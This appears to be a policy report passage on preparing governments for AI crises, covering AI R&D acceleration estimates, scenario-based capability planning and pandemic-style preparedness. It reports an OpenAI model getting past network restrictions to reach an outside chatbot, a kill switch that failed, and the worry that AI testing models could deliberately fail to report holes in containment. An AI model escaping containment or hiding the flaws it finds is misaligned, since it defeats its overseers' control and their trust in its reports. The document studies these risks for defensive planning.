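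Estimates of the speed-up changed quickly too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "at least" 1.5 times in an Anthropic document from about six weeks earlier, about 1.7 in another, and 1.9 once METR included unreleased models. Some of this increase reflects better data rather than faster progress.

But the August report was also too reassuring on the day Anthropic published it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

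METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Given this range, "not yet" was a defensible best guess. The omission was more serious, because readers of an early warning need to know that the company thinks it may already have crossed the line.

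Anthropic changed its public position within days of the review. It had said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) noted on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, in the amended filing described earlier, Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold.

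Outsiders can't fully settle the disagreement because parts of METR's assessment are redacted. METR's work was also going to include a check of how Anthropic divides its computing power, but Anthropic removed that check from the scope. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

### OpenAI's pause and its containment tests

OpenAI rebuilt much of its research infrastructure after the July breach, but the new defences failed within about two months. One of its models used a configuration error to get past the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and strengthened its defences.

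OpenAI gave a fuller account in November. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which it considers the most responsible choice given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security. It also accepts that several layers of isolation can't guarantee containment, so it has its strongest models continually attack the barriers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report. The models try to reach the real internet, break out of their restricted environments, and contact other AI agents that should be isolated from them.

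OpenAI has also changed how it stops a model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the company's "kill switch" had failed in September. The new control works through the computers that run the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch. If the central control system breaks down, frontier research models stop producing output, which gives staff a strong reason to repair the system quickly.

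### Where the comparison with stored equipment fails

Testing containment, like inspecting a warehouse, can reveal faults before an emergency and is more reliable than a record stating that the equipment is in order. American officials had counted as ready ventilators that reached hospitals without hoses, and OpenAI had an off switch that did not work when staff needed it. Regular trials could have found both faults.

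But a good test result means much less for a safeguard that people are attacking. In the American tests of old respirators, 98% passed, so a nurse who picked one at random would very probably have got a good one. Unlike a virus, an attacker can search for the failures. If a filter blocks 98% of attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once, and can then reuse or share the method.

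Developers also can't predict when a safeguard will stop working. A stockpile manager who knows how long masks last can schedule their replacement, but a filter may work for years or fail the day somebody publishes a new jailbreak. Developers therefore can't rely on an annual inspection. They need to retest safeguards when they release a stronger model, when a new attack method appears, and when they connect the model to new tools or users.

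AI safeguards are much easier to repair than protective equipment. Software does not deteriorate in storage, and a developer can correct a filter for every customer at once, while British hospitals had to wait about a year for gowns. But mistakes spread just as widely. One wrong setting removed Anthropic's classifiers from an entire group of users, whereas a torn mask endangers its wearer and perhaps a few others.

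Updates can also make a safeguard less strict. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the change is meant to give legitimate researchers wider access to the model. That access may well be worth the risk, but test results for the old filter don't show how well the new one works.

Finally, OpenAI uses AI models to look for holes in the barriers around other AI models, and these testing models may be unreliable in a way that a mask-testing machine is not. If the testing model is weaker than the one in training, it may miss holes that the stronger model would find. It might also deliberately fail to report holes, and its report would look the same as if the barriers were sound. OpenAI could check for both problems by sometimes leaving a known hole in a harmless test environment and seeing whether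 the testing model reports it.

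## Planning for many possible AI crises at once

When an AI safeguard fails badly, a government may have to deal with the results, and it can't know in advance what kind of crisis it will face. Capability-based planning lets it prepare without guessing. Planners describe a wide range of emergencies without first ranking them by likelihood, work out what a responder would have to do in each, and invest in the abilities that are useful in many of them. The US Department of Homeland Security began adopting the method from the military in 2004.

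### Ranking risks or testing capabilities

Governments usually start by ranking risks. According to a UK progress report on national resilience (UK Government, 2026), the department responsible for each risk estimates how likely it is over the next two to five years and how much harm it would do, and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for planners.

Ranking risks by expected loss works well when the estimates are fairly good. A 1% chance of losing £10 billion is an expected loss of £100 million, which officials can compare with other risks. But if experts can't agree whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%, the expected loss could be anywhere from £10 million to £1 billion, and the risk could belong near the bottom of the list or near the top. Many AI risks have this problem because experts disagree enormously about when particular capabilities will arrive.

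Chorev and Predd (2025) add in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that leaders rarely get to choose their crises. American policymakers could see many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest versions of what followed.

The UK also tests its response capabilities directly. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 of them, and for the first time the government set up a dedicated team to challenge the findings. The assessment is internal, and the government has said only that it is acting on the "systemic findings", so outsiders can't tell which capabilities were weak.

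This only partly addresses mismatch, because the assessment measures the 23 capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios. It can show that the country has too little of something a scenario requires, but it is likely to miss a capability that no scenario requires. The influenza plan left out mass testing for this reason. The government is reviewing its risk assessment method, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for a single risk, and will start applying the lessons in 2027.

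British planning likely has a gap for sudden AI crises, because the government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up over years. Its risk register does include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and some of the response would be the same whether a person or an AI system was behind the attack. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, the UK government makes this argument more generally, saying that because officials can't perfectly predict how risks will unfold, they prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services.

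### From scenarios to capabilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose a method that starts with a deliberately varied set of AI scenarios. They chose four classes of threat and asked three yes-or-no questions about each.

| Threat class | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few people have the AI capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
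| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the user have the authority to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological harm | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the user have the authority to use AI this way? | Do only a few people have the AI capability? |
| Cyber harm | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few people have the AI capability? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

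Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each one. When several fit, they chose the most severe. Eight combinations for each of four classes should give 32 scenarios, but the researchers describe a full matrix of 28 and use 29 in one comparison.

They then listed 65 government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing (the action) a deployed AI model (the target). A rater considers one capability in one scenario and gives up to five ratings:

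| Rating | What the rater decides | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Whether the scenario creates a need for the capability | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Whether a competent government could improvise it in time | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Whether the response would fail without it, with no realistic substitute | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much it would change the outcome | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
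| Externalities | What using it would cost other people | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe harm) |

If a capability isn't applicable, the rater leaves the rest blank. An early intervention tends to work better and cost less, but a government has less time to improvise it. Raters therefore judge effectiveness at the first moment when a sensible government would both know it should act and be able to.

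A government then applies a decision rule that reflects its priorities. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for externalities. Here is how it would work for the power to order a company to cut off access to an AI model, with five scenarios and invented ratings:

| Scenario | Applicable | Effectiveness | Externalities | Passes? |
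|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a public model to attack hospital computers | Yes | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| A public model helps someone plan a biological attack | Yes | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| A model that runs much of the power grid malfunctions | Yes | 3 | 3 | No |
| A stolen model runs on hidden servers | Yes | 1 | 1 | No |
| Officials use a secret model to seize power | No | – | – | No |

The capability passes in two of the five scenarios, so it scores 40%. Under a stricter "decisive-only" rule, which requires a 3 for effectiveness, it passes only in the first scenario and scores 20%. Under other rules, a capability passes only if it harms nobody else, or only if it has no substitute.

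The example also shows that the name "no-regret" is not quite accurate, because the rule counts the scenarios where a capability helps at an acceptable cost but subtracts nothing for those where using it would be disastrous. This is a limited concern, since a government that can cut off a model can choose not to when the power grid depends on it. The scores are also sensitive to individual judgements. If a second rater gave the power grid scenario a 2 for externalities, the score would rise from 40% to 60%. With 28 scenarios, the same change would move it by less than four points.

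### What the first ratings found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Their own team did the rating, and no capability got more than two ratings. They offer the results as an illustration of the method and don't hold strongly to the ranking.

With that warning, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start work on them before it has settled its strategy or its attitude to risk. But most of the rules accept any capability that scores at least 2 for effectiveness, so their broad agreement isn't surprising. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios (about one in 28). Containing deployed models did best, at 32% (about nine in 28). The ranking therefore depends on whether a government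 wants to stop a crisis or be useful in as many crises as possible.

Coordination is still a sensible place to start because it is cheap. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking that officials already have working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators.

The researchers judged that a government could reliably improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. The gap between what the scenarios required and what officials could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological harm and 36% for cyber harm, where existing institutions could do more. This ordering is plausible because countries already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

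Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently, the response would work only 28% of the time. Counting how many scenarios each capability suits can't show this risk, just as counting ventilators didn't show whether hospitals had the staff and sedatives to use them.

The study also describes gaps in laws and companies' safety policies. The thresholds in developers' policies trigger action only by the developers themselves. European and Californian law now requires companies to report serious AI incidents, but a report achieves little unless the official who receives it can check it and act on it.

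### Who chooses the scenarios?

A varied set of scenarios can still reflect its writers' fears. In the 2000s the US government derived a list of target capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. If planners count each scenario equally, they will rate a capability that helps only against terrorism as useful in 80% of cases and one that helps only in the other three scenarios as useful in 20%, even if hurricanes and epidemics are far more common than attacks.

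Those numbers may overstate the effect on the American list. GAO reported in 2005 that most of the 36 target capabilities applied to all kinds of emergency, and that special ones were needed mainly to prevent attacks. Federal grants emphasised terrorism, but local responders could also use the money to prepare for other disasters. The scenarios could still have distorted how much of each capability planners thought they needed.

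The list also proved hard to use. In 2008, according to GAO's *Emergency Management*, the Department of Homeland Security was still working out how to measure the country's preparedness against the list and had not finished an inventory of federal response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues note that the scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. They recommend revisiting an AI scenario library whenever agreed warning signs appear.

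Their own library has biases too, which they state openly. Large-scale manipulation of the public has no class of its own. The preference for severe scenarios skews the results towards catastrophe, and the scenarios fit a future of rapid AI progress better than a slow one. Giving every scenario equal weight is also a judgement, because each class then gets roughly a quarter of the influence, however likely it is. Planners could weight the scenarios by likelihood, but that would require the forecasts they were trying to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to try several sets of weights and trust only the priorities that rank near the top under all of them.

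### Specialised, general or mixed safeguards

Even when the scenarios are well chosen, general capacity may help a little against every threat but not enough against any of them. Suppose one of two equally harmful threats is coming. Threat A is familiar, such as a novice using AI to make a biological weapon, and developers can build a specialised filter against it. Nobody has thought of threat B, so the only protection is general, such as monitoring models and being able to shut them down quickly. A government can spend its whole budget on either safeguard or split it between them. The table shows the share of harm prevented, using invented numbers.

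| Spending | If A arrives | If B arrives | Average if A is 20% likely | Average if A is 50% likely | Average if A is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All specialised | 90% | 10% | 26% | 50% | 74% |
| All general | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half on each | 75% | 40% | 47% | 57.5% | 68% |

The general safeguard is best if the chance of A is below about 29%, the specialised one is best if it is above about 67%, and the mix is best in between. The mix can be best because, in this example, the first half of the money spent on each safeguard achieves more than the second half, which is often true. If every pound achieved the same amount, the mix would prevent 70% of the harm from A and 30% of the harm from B, and it could at most equal the better of the two single safeguards.

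The best choice also depends on how much harm each threat would do. If A would do three times as much damage as B, the specialised safeguard is best once A is more than 40% likely. This is a fair argument for special protection against a few extreme dangers. A planner who refuses to estimate the odds and wants the best result in the worst case would choose the general safeguard, because it prevents at least 50% of the harm whichever threat arrives.

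But an average doesn't show whether a safeguard prevents enough harm. If a country must prevent at least 70% of the harm to avoid catastrophe, the general safeguard fails against both threats, while the other two options succeed against A. The pilot ratings suggest that this is a real problem, since mobilising institutions was useful nearly everywhere but almost never decisive.

### One response plan may not be enough

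An exercise by the research organisation RAND shows another limit on general plans. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue agents had already spread so widely.

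The players did agree on three priorities: analysing AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, making critical infrastructure more resilient, and writing a detailed response plan before the crisis. The first two would help regardless of who was behind the attack. A role-playing exercise can't show whether the responses would work, but it is good evidence that people would disagree about them if they didn't know who the attacker was.

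In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that even loss of control needs two kinds of response. Accidents might happen when many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, for example by competing for energy or money. Such accidents need automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash, because the problem ends once the systems stop interacting.

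Officials need a planned series of increasingly strong measures for an AI system that deliberately resists control. They might isolate it first, then shut down networks and data centres, and in the most extreme case cut off electricity. They would also have to find any hidden copies before restoring service, or the crisis could start again.

This distinction is useful, but it depends on recognising which kind of incident is happening, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework. The proposals for resilience are easier to apply. Backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine would make a drastic shutdown less harmful, so leaders would be more willing to order one in time. They would also help in disasters unrelated to AI.

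### Borrowing from pandemic preparedness

Some researchers want governments to prepare for AI emergencies much as they prepare for pandemics. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, argues for this in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review. Wasil was concerned that a 2023 presidential order told agencies to test AI models for dangerous capabilities but did not say what the government should do if a test found one.

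Wasil took the White House pandemic office as a model. An equivalent for AI would clarify which agency does what, look for threats that no agency covers, run drills, work with other countries and advise the president directly, which could save days in a fast-moving crisis. But an office that depends on the president's interest is fragile, and the pandemic office has since lost most of its staff.

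Wasil also sees important differences between pandemics and AI emergencies. Scientists understand biological agents much better than they understand advanced AI models, and some of the most worrying AI systems don't exist yet. Regulators already oversee dangerous biological research, whereas the most powerful AI comes from technology companies with a culture of moving fast. AI threats are also more varied and include terrorists misusing a model, a foreign rival deploying an unsafe one, and a system escaping control.

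The last difference is the most serious objection to copying pandemic plans. Wasil describes biological threats as relatively similar to one another because they all involve biological agents. Yet influenza and COVID-19 are both viral respiratory diseases, and their differences still undermined several countries' plans. A single plan for AI emergencies, which are likely to vary more, would probably do worse. Roles, drills and access to leaders are safer to copy because they don't depend on the details of the threat.

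Drills have a mixed record, though. South Korea's exercise in December 2019 led quickly to better testing, but American and British exercises revealed serious problems that officials then left unfixed. An AI drill therefore needs someone with the authority and budget to fix the problems it reveals.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into ten recommendations for the US government. They include a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills, written plans with agreed triggers, and inspectors based inside AI companies. The government would also regularly interview the companies' employees and run a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies. The interviews and hotline would help when the first people to notice a danger work for a private company and don't know whom to tell, a problem pandemic planners rarely have.

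Wasil and colleagues based their recommendations on three scenarios: loss of control, theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and users getting past a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Mengesha and colleagues list this work among studies that examine only one class of threat, which is unfair because it covers three. But their broader criticism, that Wasil and colleagues picked the scenarios by hand, is sound.

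At least one of those scenarios has held up well so far. In it, one generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times faster and the next makes it ten times faster, after which the company loses control. METR recently estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is close to the start of that scenario, but the estimate is little evidence about whether the rest would follow.

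Other proposals put more emphasis on prevention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) recommends protecting model weights from theft and building stronger safety cultures at AI developers. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the industry was also preparing for worst-case scenarios. A company's plan to protect itself from public anger can't replace a government's plan to protect the public, though both would need accurate information in the first hours of a crisis.

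Few governments seem ready to act on such information. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public documents. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only around 40% had them for responding to incidents and recovering afterwards. Fewer than 30% had them for sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders. Only about a fifth had them for reducing risks and controlling how AI systems are deployed, one of the lowest scores in the survey. This capability is close to the one that Mengesha and colleagues most often rated as decisive. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the survey would miss secret plans.
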